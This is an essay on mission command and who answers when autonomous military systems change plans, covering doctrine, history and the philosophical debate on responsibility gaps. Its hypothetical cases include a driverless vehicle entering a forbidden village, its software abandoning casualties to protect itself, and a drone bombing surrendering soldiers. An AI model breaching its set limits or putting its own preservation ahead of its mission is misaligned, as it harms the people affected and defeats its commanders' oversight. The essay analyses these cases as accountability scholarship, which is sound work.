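# Human discretion and accountability when autonomous systems change plans in the field

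## Orders that leave room to decide

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a task, and the subordinate chooses how to carry it out. When the plan stops working, the subordinate may change it without waiting for permission, so long as the change serves the stated purpose. The commander remains accountable for the outcome. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada among the countries whose forces say they follow this approach, and NATO has made it its alliance-wide command philosophy.

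Armies developed this kind of order for human subordinates. They now also use machines that choose some of their own actions, and a machine in the field encounters the same blocked roads and unexpected enemies as a lieutenant. Whether a commander can give a machine the same latitude as an officer and still answer for the result depends on what that latitude includes.

### Why armies delegate

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on delegation, justifies it on the grounds that no plan covers every possibility, no one person knows enough to make every important decision, and no one could keep up with the number of decisions that combat requires. The enemy does something odd, a route becomes impassable, or units use up supplies faster than the staff expected. The officer on the spot often sees this first, and by the time a distant superior has learned of it and sent new orders,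 it may be too late to act.

Histories of mission command often begin with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Samuel White, in the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025), blames the defeat on rigid central control, which could not match the speed and initiative of Napoleon's commanders. He credits the alternative to the Prussian reformers Scharnhorst, Gneisenau and, later, Helmuth von Moltke. The link to 1806 is probably less direct. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, treats the early reforms as an intellectual starting point and dates the concept itself to 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and set about reforming the army. In a cabinet order of 16 December, he warned that superiors who stepped in too early kept their subordinates from learning independence, and he made it the generals'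 duty to oppose the habit.

Jörg Muth, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, looks for the roots of mission command as far back as the seventeenth century, but he too picks 1858 as the year someone first put the system into words. Moltke, then acting chief of staff, was appalled by the amount of paper he saw at the annual staff war games. His rule was that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot work out alone. Muth thinks nobody has since defined mission command more clearly.

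In an essay of 1871, Moltke argued that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it. No plan therefore extends "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force", as translated in WIST, a collection of quotations. The popular version, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, oversimplifies this, because Moltke did believe in calculating how to mobilise and concentrate an army. He doubted plans for anything after the first major encounter. At that stage, he thought, a commander who kept intervening took over others' work and added to his own until he could no longer finish it.

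Much of the writing on mission command includes an anecdote set in the war of 1866 against Austria. In it, a Prussian major excuses himself by saying that he only followed orders, and his commander replies that the king made him a major because he would know when not to obey. The evidence for this exchange is thin, and the story is better evidence of what Prussian commanders liked to repeat than of what happened in 1866. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* finds the remark in an essay by Prince Friedrich Karl, a general who was enthusiastic about the reforms, but in his version an unnamed general rebukes an unnamed staff officer, and he gives no circumstances.

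Many officers resisted giving junior leaders this independence. Generals such as Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski feared that an infantry attack, which depends on massing men and fire, would lose cohesion if every junior leader improvised, and they wanted binding, uniform procedures. The field manual of 1888 still committed the army to independence for junior leaders, but the argument continued into the next century. Some German officers revived it between the world wars by asking whether radio had removed the friction that justified delegation.

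Hill and Niemi (2017) share that doubt in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, where they object to treating delegation as the normal way to command. They point out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked only because nobody inside the formation made independent decisions. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time, which may mean a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. The U.S. Army accepts part of this argument. Its doctrine calls for tighter control over the landing phase of an air assault than over the ground manoeuvre that follows. How much to delegate depends on who knows what, and when, and technology changes both.

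### What an order fixes and what it leaves open

U.S. Army doctrine uses three terms to describe how orders leave room to decide. Commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. It should be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember, and anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. A mission order assigns the result to achieve and lets the recipient choose the method. Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders, within the limits of the commander's intent.

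Initiative in this sense is a duty. The subordinate follows the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then weighs whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation and whether the new action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, the subordinate contacts the commander first. If there is no time, or if it is unclear whether to call or to act, the subordinate should act within the commander's intent and report afterwards. A 1941 Army manual warned that inaction would be censured more harshly than an error of judgement.

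A letter from the American Civil War shows how little an order needs to contain. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman about the spring campaign, in which Sherman would face Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army.

| What Grant wrote, in substance | What it fixed | What it left to Sherman |
|---|---|---|
| All parts of the army will work together, towards a common centre | The purpose of the campaign | How to fit his own movements to the others |
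| Move against Johnston's army and break it up | The opponent and the result | Route, timing, and whether to fight or outflank |
| Get as far as you can into the interior and damage the enemy's war resources | The direction and the kind of target | How far to go, what to destroy and by what means |
| Send me your plan of operation as early as you can | A duty to report | The content of the plan |

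Grant added that he did not propose to lay down a plan of campaign. Sherman replied on 10 April with his own plan. In line with the common purpose, he said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. This showed Grant that Sherman understood the purpose of his attack as well as its target. A modern order would usually add explicit limits, such as boundaries between units and rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force.

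### Three ways to depart from a plan

A deviation is any departure from the plan. It can affect the method, a limit or the purpose, and mission command permits these kinds of deviation to very different degrees.

Orders that leave room to decide are meant to let subordinates change their methods. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered about 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. They had been ordered to make two airborne assaults and form a buffer ahead of the Seventh Army's landing from the sea. Instead, small groups attacked whatever Axis forces they found nearby, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. According to the U.S. Army, some German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure. The Army's account draws on a popular military website and may be embellished, but it clearly describes men who could no longer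 use the assigned method and continued to shield the landing by other means.

Breaching a limit is harder to justify. In March 1941 Erwin Rommel, newly arrived in North Africa, was under instructions from Berlin not to mount a major attack until reinforcements came in May. He attacked within days and drove the British back across eastern Libya. He was still fighting the enemy he had been sent to fight, but his superiors had told him to wait. Research reported in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* suggests that senior German commanders consistently used their latitude to go well beyond their orders, while officers at the lower tactical levels showed much less independence. Some limits can reasonably give way when they no longer serve a purpose, such as a line on a map that keeps two units from colliding when one of them is no longer there. This reasoning does not extend to the laws of war,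 which no superior could have waived either.

A subordinate revises an order's purpose by replacing the commander's goal with a different one. Disciplined initiative does not permit this, because it is justified only by serving the commander's purpose. In May 1944 Harold Alexander, the Allied commander in Italy, wanted the American general Mark Clark to break out of the Anzio beachhead and cut the road at Valmontone, behind the German Tenth Army. Clark instead turned most of his force towards Rome. He took the city on 4 June, but much of the Tenth Army got away, and historians still argue about how many Germans he could have trapped.

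Officers can disguise disobedience as a change of method. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* describes German officers of the Second World War who followed their own operational preferences while claiming to obey the order "to destroy the enemy". Almost any action can be said to serve a purpose that broad. To tell loyal improvisation from disobedience, a commander has to state the purpose narrowly enough that some actions would fail to serve it.

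### Weak and strong discretion

Discretion is authority to choose among courses of action when an order does not settle which to take. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing about judges in "The Model of Rules" (1967), used a military example to distinguish two senses of the word. If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant may find it hard to say who they are and must use judgement, but the order supplies a standard and he can get it wrong. Dworkin called this weak discretion. If the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men, the order sets no standard for the choice, and the sergeant has strong discretion. Others may still criticise him for choosing stupidly or unfairly, but not for disobeying.

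Officers under mission command have mostly weak discretion. Sherman had to decide what counted as a war resource and how far "as far as you can" was. He had no formula for either decision, but Grant could have judged his answers mistaken by the intent of the order. Officers have strong discretion where two options serve the intent equally well and nothing else in the order bears on the choice. Dworkin also noted another weak sense of discretion, in which an official has the last say because nobody else can review the decision. Field officers often have this kind too in practice, because an attack has already happened by the time a superior hears of it.

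Weak discretion is harder to exercise than strong discretion. Anyone can follow an order to pick any five men for a patrol, but picking the five most experienced requires understanding what kind of experience that patrol needs. The U.S. Army accordingly makes competence, mutual trust and shared understanding preconditions of mission command, and expects commanders to give subordinates more authority as they see them exercise judgement.

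### Answering for the outcome

Delegation raises the question of who answers for a subordinate's bad choice, and writers on the subject use several terms that should be kept distinct. Responsibility means that an outcome can properly be attributed to a person, for praise, blame or repair. Accountability means that a person must explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Legal liability is narrower and means that a court can punish a person, or make them pay, because the facts meet the terms of a legal rule.

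Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they are always accountable for what happens or fails to happen in their command. Subordinates are accountable to the commander for how they use the authority they receive. The doctrine holds commanders "solely responsible" for their subordinates' actions, but elsewhere it gives subordinates responsibility for fulfilling the commander's intent. These two statements are consistent only if being responsible means answering for the outcome in the first and having a duty to perform in the second.

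The Brereton Report, an official inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan, found no evidence that commanders at platoon level or above knew of the killings or were recklessly indifferent to them. It also observed that close supervision of subordinates did not fit the theory of mission command. White objects in the Lieber Institute article that mission command delegates decisions but not accountability. A commander who delegates is still accountable to his superiors for having working systems to detect crime. Whether he is also criminally liable is a separate question, governed by the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

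Philosophers usually name two conditions for blaming someone fairly. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what was likely to result. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused acts done under compulsion or in ignorance. Accountability doesn't require either one, so a ship's captain may lose his command over a collision that happened while he slept. When a human subordinate deviates and does harm, it is usually clear who can be blamed, because the subordinate normally controlled and foresaw the act even if the commander did neither.

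### When the subordinate is a machine

This problem has drawn the most attention in the case of weapons. A U.S. Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Hepworth and colleagues describe this definition as the most commonly cited. No definition is universally accepted, and most writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. For example, a system may steer itself but leave the choice of target to a person.

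Autonomous systems also move, scout, carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and they deviate from plans just as readily in these tasks. Suppose a commander sends a driverless vehicle to bring two casualties to an aid station by the valley road, and forbids it to enter a certain village. Shelling closes the road. If the vehicle takes a track over the ridge, it has changed the method. If it drives through the village, it has breached a limit. If its software turns it back to avoid losing the vehicle, it has put keeping the vehicle intact ahead of the mission's purpose. The casualties may die in any of these cases, even though the vehicle carries no weapon.

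Some officers expect commanders to give machines the same kind of discretion they give people. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine a soldier giving an autonomous swarm an objective, its wider purpose and its limits, much as Grant did with Sherman. They say the soldier and the algorithm must first share a set of reference points, of the kind that officers acquire through years of common schooling and exercises. Hill and Niemi instead expect meaningful control to move up to higher headquarters, because a swarm that coordinates itself at machine speed leaves a junior leader no time to intervene usefully.

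The vehicle on the valley road differs from a lieutenant in two ways that are new to mission command. A lieutenant who drove through the village could explain the decision and take the blame for it, but if the vehicle does the same, someone has to specify who is accountable for the deviation. The lieutenant would also have been applying a standard, weighing what the commander wanted against what the commander had forbidden. It is an open question whether a machine can exercise that kind of discretion or only carries out choices that people made before the road was closed.

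## The view that the commander answers for everything the machine does

Most armed forces already have a rule that covers the vehicle on the valley road. They would hold the commander who sent it responsible for what it did, just as they hold a commander responsible for what a lieutenant does with delegated authority. On this view, armies need no new rule for a machine that changes its own plan, because it is one more thing under command.

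### The rule in army and naval regulations

The U.S. Army's regulation on command, *AR 600–20* (2025), states that "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." Commanders assign portions of their responsibility and authority to subordinates, and may hold those subordinates responsible for their own actions, but they keep overall responsibility. Delegation therefore makes a second person answerable without releasing the commander. The edition that replaced it, *Army Command Policy* (2026), lists no change to this rule in its summary of changes.

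Under an older U.S. Army manual, commanders must answer for how they use their authority, as well as for the mission and their soldiers' lives. Deciding how much latitude to give a machine is one use of that authority, so a commander can be at fault for the decision even if the machine behaves well.

*The Commanding Officer* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), which applies to the U.S. Navy, makes a commanding officer's responsibility for the command "absolute" unless competent authority relieves the officer of it. Delegating details to subordinates does not reduce this responsibility. Under the same rules, commanding officers who depart from their orders do so on their own responsibility and must report the circumstances immediately. Engineers can build a machine that reports its deviations, but it can't take responsibility for them.

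Naval custom can be harsher than the written rule. After a serious collision or grounding, a navy may remove the captain even if he was asleep and another officer had the watch. His superiors can remove him because they have lost confidence in him, without proof that he caused the accident. The reasoning is that the captain judged the watch officer competent, wrote the standing orders and decided when the crew should wake him. A captain who knows that being asleep is no defence also has a strong reason to train the watch properly.

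Brian Michelson, a retired U.S. Army officer writing in The Strategy Bridge, points out that formal investigations into groundings and other accidents can end in the commander's removal, but also in criminal charges, changes to equipment or training, or exoneration. He thinks the same procedures would work for armed robots. He imagines a newly fielded, AI-controlled attack helicopter that mistakenly kills or wounds dozens of civilians. If the helicopter were a crewed gunship, he observes, this would briefly describe the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, which killed 42 people.

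Michelson proposes that commanders decide how much freedom each machine has, much as they do for units under air-defence orders. Under "weapons hold" a unit fires only when fired upon, under "weapons tight" only at targets it has positively identified as enemy, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. A commander who chose "weapons free" in a crowded town would have to justify that choice.

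The Kunduz comparison is weaker on one point, because investigators could question the gunship's crew about what they saw and thought, but for a machine they would depend on its records. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, regards such records as an advantage because an audit trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, likewise argues that autonomous weapons make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. This is convincing for the commander's own actions, since a log can preserve the exact order and limits, but less convincing for the machine's choices. A log may show that the vehicle rejected the ridge track and chose the village without showing whether its commander should have expected that.

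### From taking the risk to owning the result

That armies assign responsibility this way does not show that they are right to. The moral argument for the rule has four steps.

1. The commander chose to send the machine, and could have sent a human crew or nobody.
2. The commander knew that it might deviate, since the ability to change plans was a reason for using it.
3. The commander accepted this risk for a benefit, such as rescuing two casualties without endangering a driver.
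4. A person who knowingly takes a risk for a benefit owns the result, including a result they did not want.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. Critics such as Robert Sparrow object that commanders cannot be responsible for decisions they did not control. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have enough of it.

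Himmelreich discusses a drone whose commander orders it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order with which the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and without which it would occur in none of them. The commander did not control the bombing of this column, because in similar situations the drone would have picked another target or none. But the commander did control whether a drone went out that might bomb some target. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and thinks control over it is enough to help ground responsibility.

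Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer can't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that. Because the commander, unlike the killer, means well, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue. A rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for the decision to take the risk, even though the leader intended the opposite result.

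The commander controls quite little in Himmelreich's account. "Some target or no target is bombed" is true whatever happens, so the commander decides only whether to deploy a machine with that range of possible results. This is enough to make the commander answerable for deploying it, but it does not make the particular bombing the commander's act, and Himmelreich does not claim that it does.

A commander must also have been able to foresee the danger. Himmelreich thinks this condition is easy to meet, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and armed forces test new systems and tell commanders how often they fail. He leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took. This matters a great deal for machines that choose their own means, because a commander can expect the vehicle to get stuck on a bad road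 without foreseeing that it will drive through a village it was told to avoid.

### Responsibility along the chain of command

The officer who gives the order rarely chose the machine. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits what each may do. He thinks this settles who is responsible for autonomous weapons. A ministry bought the vehicle, a headquarters approved its use near villages, a staff officer loaded the map and a commander sent it out. Each could answer for their own decisions.

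Several people can each be fully to blame for different failures that lead to the same harm. Schieman illustrates this in *The Soldier's Share* with Steven Green, an American private who took part in murdering an Iraqi family of four. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but he remained on duty. Schieman argues that his superiors would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone, because they kept arming a man they had reason to think could not tell combatants from civilians. A commander could make the same mistake with a machine.

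When offices share responsibility, each can blame another. The Army's rule guards against this by leaving overall responsibility with the commander, but it gives little guidance on how to divide the blame when the machine was defective before the commander received it.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, propose a way to divide responsibility. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must achieve. Suppose an engineer designs a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck across and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building it to survive such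 a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

Public authorities would set the required reliability for autonomous weapons, engineers would build weapons that met it, and commanders would use them only within the specified conditions. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the deaths that followed. Some civilians might still die even if everyone did their duty. In Simpson and Müller's example, a weapon that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants could still be permissible to use, and then nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

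Simpson and Müller set two conditions to keep this from becoming a licence to protect one's own soldiers at the expense of the enemy's civilians. The risk to civilians must be lower than an all-human force would impose, and as low as technology allows. They accept that the soldiers gain more than the civilians do, and compare this with a policy for 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, or 40 expected deaths in total. Removing the risk for half of them and cutting it to 1 in 1 million for the rest would leave 10 expected deaths and make nobody worse off. A policy that left 11 expected deaths but raised the risk for 1 million people would be objectionable, because it sacrifices those people for the others.

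The scheme depends on knowing the conditions in which a machine will operate. A vehicle that picks its own route can leave the conditions in which engineers tested it without anyone deciding that it should. The commander could still be at fault for setting loose limits, or the engineers for failing to make it stop, but the tolerance level alone does not determine which.

### Comparing the machine with a missile, a dog and a soldier

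Defenders of the commander's responsibility often compare the machine with something commanders already answer for, most simply a guided missile. Schieman uses the U.S. Navy's Captor mine of the late 1970s, which lay under water and launched a torpedo when it detected what it classified as a Soviet submarine. The mine could make mistakes, but the officers who laid it controlled where, when and how it was used, so they could keep it out of shipping lanes and answer for the remaining danger.

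But Captor could do only one thing. Its commanders did not know which vessel it would attack, but they knew how it would attack and roughly where. When a machine chooses its own means, its commander has to anticipate new kinds of error as well as how often a known kind will occur. One response is to restrict the machine until it resembles Captor. Miller argues that even unpredictable, self-learning weapons may be acceptable under restricted conditions, and Filler thinks that nobody may use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they would use it. Both restrictions make the commander's responsibility easier to defend by reducing the discretion that made the machine useful.

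When a handler sends a working dog after a scent, the dog chooses how to follow it. If the dog bites the wrong person, we expect the handler to answer for the bite. We don't think this leaves a troubling gap in responsibility, even though the dog can't be guilty. Himmelreich notes that his own definition of a responsibility gap would also cover harms done by animals, and he takes this as a reason to ask why such gaps should matter morally.

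But the handler has usually trained with that dog for months, knows the mistakes dogs tend to make, works within sight of it and can call it back. A commander may have received the vehicle last week, may lose contact with it behind the first hill, and may not know that a software update has changed what it does when a road is blocked and the detour runs through a village it has been ordered to avoid. The vehicle also has to interpret an order whose purpose and limits can conflict, while the dog only follows a scent.

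The human soldier is the closest comparison for discretion. Himmelreich thinks an autonomous weapon resembles a subordinate soldier in that it can form plans and act on them. Commanders answer for soldiers whose individual decisions they do not control, so if the comparison holds, they could answer for machines in the same way.

Schieman also thinks that commanders are responsible, but sees a problem when communications fail. A commander then expects soldiers to work out a reasonable course of action from the context and the commander's intent, but it would be inappropriate to trust a system like Captor to do this. A soldier also bears a share of the blame for what he chooses, in addition to the commander's responsibility. If a machine makes the same choice, that share either passes to people higher up or falls on nobody.

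Simpson and Müller reply with the case of child soldiers. A child may be nearly competent to use a rifle without being fully responsible for firing it, but this does not excuse the adults who armed him. Simpson and Müller are right about adults who knowingly arm someone unfit. But a commander who deploys a well-tested machine that makes fewer mistakes than adult soldiers has done nothing comparable, so the child-soldier case gives no reason to blame that commander when the machine makes a mistake.

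### Whether this punishes people without fault

The main objection to the rule is that it punishes commanders who did nothing wrong. If the vehicle passed its tests, the limits were clear and the commander had no reason to expect trouble, removing the commander looks like scapegoating.

Schieman replies that command has its own duties and has always been a heavy burden. Commanders are uniquely able to ensure that those who use force under them are fit to do so. If it is unfair to hold them to this, he says, "so much the worse for fairness". A milder version of this reply is more convincing. Officers who accept command know its terms in advance and receive unusual power over other people's lives. One of those terms is losing the post when something goes badly wrong, which is a much lighter penalty than prison, for which courts normally require some personal fault.

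This view assumes that commanders have authority to match their responsibility. Under the Navy's rule, a captain does, and can train the watch officer or take him off the watch. But if a higher headquarters chose the machine, a contractor controls its software and the local commander may not refuse to use it, the commander has accepted a responsibility without the means to meet it. The rule is fair to that commander only if superiors either grant the right to test the machine, restrict it or leave it behind, or answer for the machine themselves.

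Where commanders have that power, the rule secures accountability. The commander has to explain the deviation to people who can impose consequences, and so has a reason to test the machine beforehand. The commander may also owe the victims an apology, as Himmelreich suggests, and the state may owe compensation. Simpson and Müller give the example of a drug company that knows its medicine will harm a few patients. The company may have to compensate them even though it was right to sell the drug.

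A commander can be answerable for what the machine does without deserving moral blame. Himmelreich's rescue leader is answerable for the deaths, but is blameworthy only if the decision was reckless, negligent or otherwise breached the duties of the role. But Talbert and Wolfendale argue that accidental killings of civilians by the U.S. military often reflect a relative disregard for civilians' safety, and that this attitude is enough to justify blame. On their account, a commander who too readily accepts a risk to villagers can be blameworthy for accepting it, even if nobody could have predicted the machine's route.

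Suppose two equally careful commanders send identical vehicles down a valley with the same limits. One vehicle finds a safe track, and the other drives through a village and kills a child. The army may have good reasons to remove only the second commander, since the villagers deserve an explanation and the troops may have lost confidence. But he took the same risk as the first commander, on the same evidence and for the same purpose, so it is hard to see why he deserves more blame.

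## The view that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed

If the commander whose vehicle killed the child took every reasonable precaution, the blame might belong to someone else. But if the engineers and testers were just as careful, there may be nobody left to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm that would normally call for blame but no human meets the conditions for being blamed. People who believe in such gaps can accept that the commander must answer to his superiors, but they deny that this makes it fair to blame him.

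### Machines that learn in the field

The term comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which asks who is responsible for machines that learn while in use. For ordinary machines, he thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible. The operator can learn from it what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns the house down is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode and can't control one that does.

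No manual can fully describe a machine that learns. Matthias first imagines a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself. It stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and uses these records to choose a route when it meets similar ground. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say he gave no command to go there, and the programmer can say the method was sound and the vehicle gathered the facts behind its decision after it reached Mars.

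In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and then collides with a small child. This resembles the death in the village because the robot found a better way to do something its designers wanted and hurt someone in the process.

Matthias gives several reasons why makers lose control. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a list of rules, so testers can only try inputs and watch what happens. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and it often makes them where its maker cannot see them. An operator cannot properly supervise a machine that has better information than he does or acts too fast for him.

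An army could remove one of these causes by freezing the vehicle's software after testing, so that it learned nothing new on the valley road. But the software would still be hard to read, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that responsibility gaps also occur with machines that do not learn.

Matthias would disagree with Himmelreich about what failure rates show. He thinks a statistic about how well most elevators perform doesn't help decide who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee that any one of them won't err. This conclusion is too hasty, since Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly warning of its dangers. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for sending a vehicle if its failure rate is known.

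### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the same worry to war. Like Himmelreich's drone, the AI-controlled aircraft in Sparrow's example bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He stipulates that the machine did not malfunction or confuse its orders, and that it understood the situation and had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

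1. A war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned enough from experience to make choices they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because his orders influence the machine's choice without determining it, and it is unfair to blame people for decisions they did not control.
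4. The machine is not responsible, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and we cannot punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. Therefore we cannot justly hold anyone responsible, and it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He says that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, we treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

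To defend the fourth premise, he considers docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it. None of these would punish the machine unless it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. If engineers ever built such a machine, he adds, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so armies would gain nothing by sending it in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A commander might find that a child assassin kills a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from high altitude, but he still does not control the child as he controls a bomb. The child is too independent to count as his tool and too immature to take full responsibility. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Simpson and Müller object that adults who arm children are plainly guilty. This shows that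 someone is to blame for arming the child, but Sparrow is asking who is to blame for what the child then chooses to do.

Sparrow does accept that an army could simply assign responsibility to the commander, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control. He therefore thinks these weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officers held responsible.

The third premise is the weakest. Sparrow supports it by claiming that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and always share responsibility with their commanders. He borrows Heather Roff's distinction between choosing one's own ends and having delegated power to carry out a task. Machines are autonomous only in the second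 sense, so he holds the people who delegate to them responsible. This is persuasive about the decision to delegate, but it does not settle who bears the share of blame that a human soldier would have borne.

### Why a change of plan is the hard case

Sparrow holds that if an artillery shell lands off target, the officer who ordered the firing is clearly responsible, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order.

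A vehicle confined to the valley road is much like a shell, because any harm it does will happen along a road the commander has chosen. If he allows detours, it may do harm in places he never thought about. If he also lets it decide whether to wait, turn back or travel at night without lights, it can do harm in more ways than he is likely to imagine. Each permission reduces his control over what leads to a death and his knowledge of it, which weakens both conditions for blaming him.

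The same freedom makes success more likely. A vehicle that can use any track has a better chance of reaching the aid station than one that must stop at the first shell crater. The commander can be more confident of getting the result he wants, but he gives up knowing how the vehicle will achieve it, so he finds it harder to predict what else it will do on the way.

How far this excuses him depends on the kind of deviation. If the vehicle takes the ridge track and crushes a shepherd, he meant to allow that kind of choice, and the death is fairly close to the risk he accepted. If it enters the forbidden village, he foresaw the danger and forbade entry for that reason, but he lacked control because the order, his only means of keeping the vehicle out, failed. If the software abandons the casualties to protect the vehicle, he may have had no reason even to consider that possibility.

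Ignorance does not always excuse a commander. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a properly trained commander can be culpable if he knowingly deploys an unpredictable system and it unlawfully kills civilians. Their argument narrows Matthias's gap considerably. A commander who knew he had no idea what the vehicle would do at a blocked road should have found out or kept it at base. There is a real culpability gap only if he had good grounds to trust the vehicle and it still did something he didn't expect.

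### One death and four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the lack of anyone to blame is only one of them. All four could arise when the vehicle leaves its assigned route and kills the child in the village.

Matthias and Sparrow describe a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because nobody intended the death or could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The programmer, the tester, the officer who loaded the map and the commander would each have a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who expect to be excused will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that angry people will look for a scapegoat. They also point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before artificial intelligence, because many people contribute to a decision and none of them is at fault for the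 whole.

A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their conduct to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis. If the child's father asks the commander why the vehicle did not take the ridge track, the commander may not know. The engineers may not know either, or their company may keep the software secret. The gap can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, for example if the commander forgot to enter the limit.

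Public accountability is the more formal duty of officials to explain themselves to a body such as a parliament or an inquiry. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think automation weakens it by moving discretion to people the public cannot see. Public agencies once left many decisions to officials who dealt with citizens directly. When the agencies automated their work, programmers and data analysts took over much of this discretion, and many of them worked for private companies. The same could have happened with the vehicle. Someone had to decide how heavily its software should weigh entering a forbidden area against delay to wounded soldiers. If a contractor's programmer set that weighting, she exercised discretion that would once have belonged to an officer, and an inquiry might never hear of her.

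Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. An active responsibility gap exists when people do not recognise this duty or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The engineers may think that their job is to move casualties quickly and that villages are the army's concern. The commander may know that he should test the vehicle on a blocked road but give in to superiors who want it in service. In such cases someone may still be to blame for the child's death, because an engineer who should have asked how the vehicle treats forbidden areas, but never did, was careless.

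Researchers also disagree about who should decide what counts as careless. Simpson and Müller would accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame, if authorities set a strict standard of reliability and everyone met it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody yet knows how to set such a standard for artificial intelligence as we do for bridges. They think leaving it to engineers would be a mistake, because engineers may honestly believe they did all they could when an informed public would disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what is reasonable.

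### Many people who owe an answer

Perhaps there seems to be a culpability gap only because we are looking for one culprit, when several people are each partly responsible. This closes the gap if each of them did something wrong. For example, four people may each have overlooked a small problem, and their mistakes together may explain the death. Even then, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that laws based on individual fault deal well with many small faults. But if everyone took proper care, nobody is culpable, and the gap remains however many people were involved.

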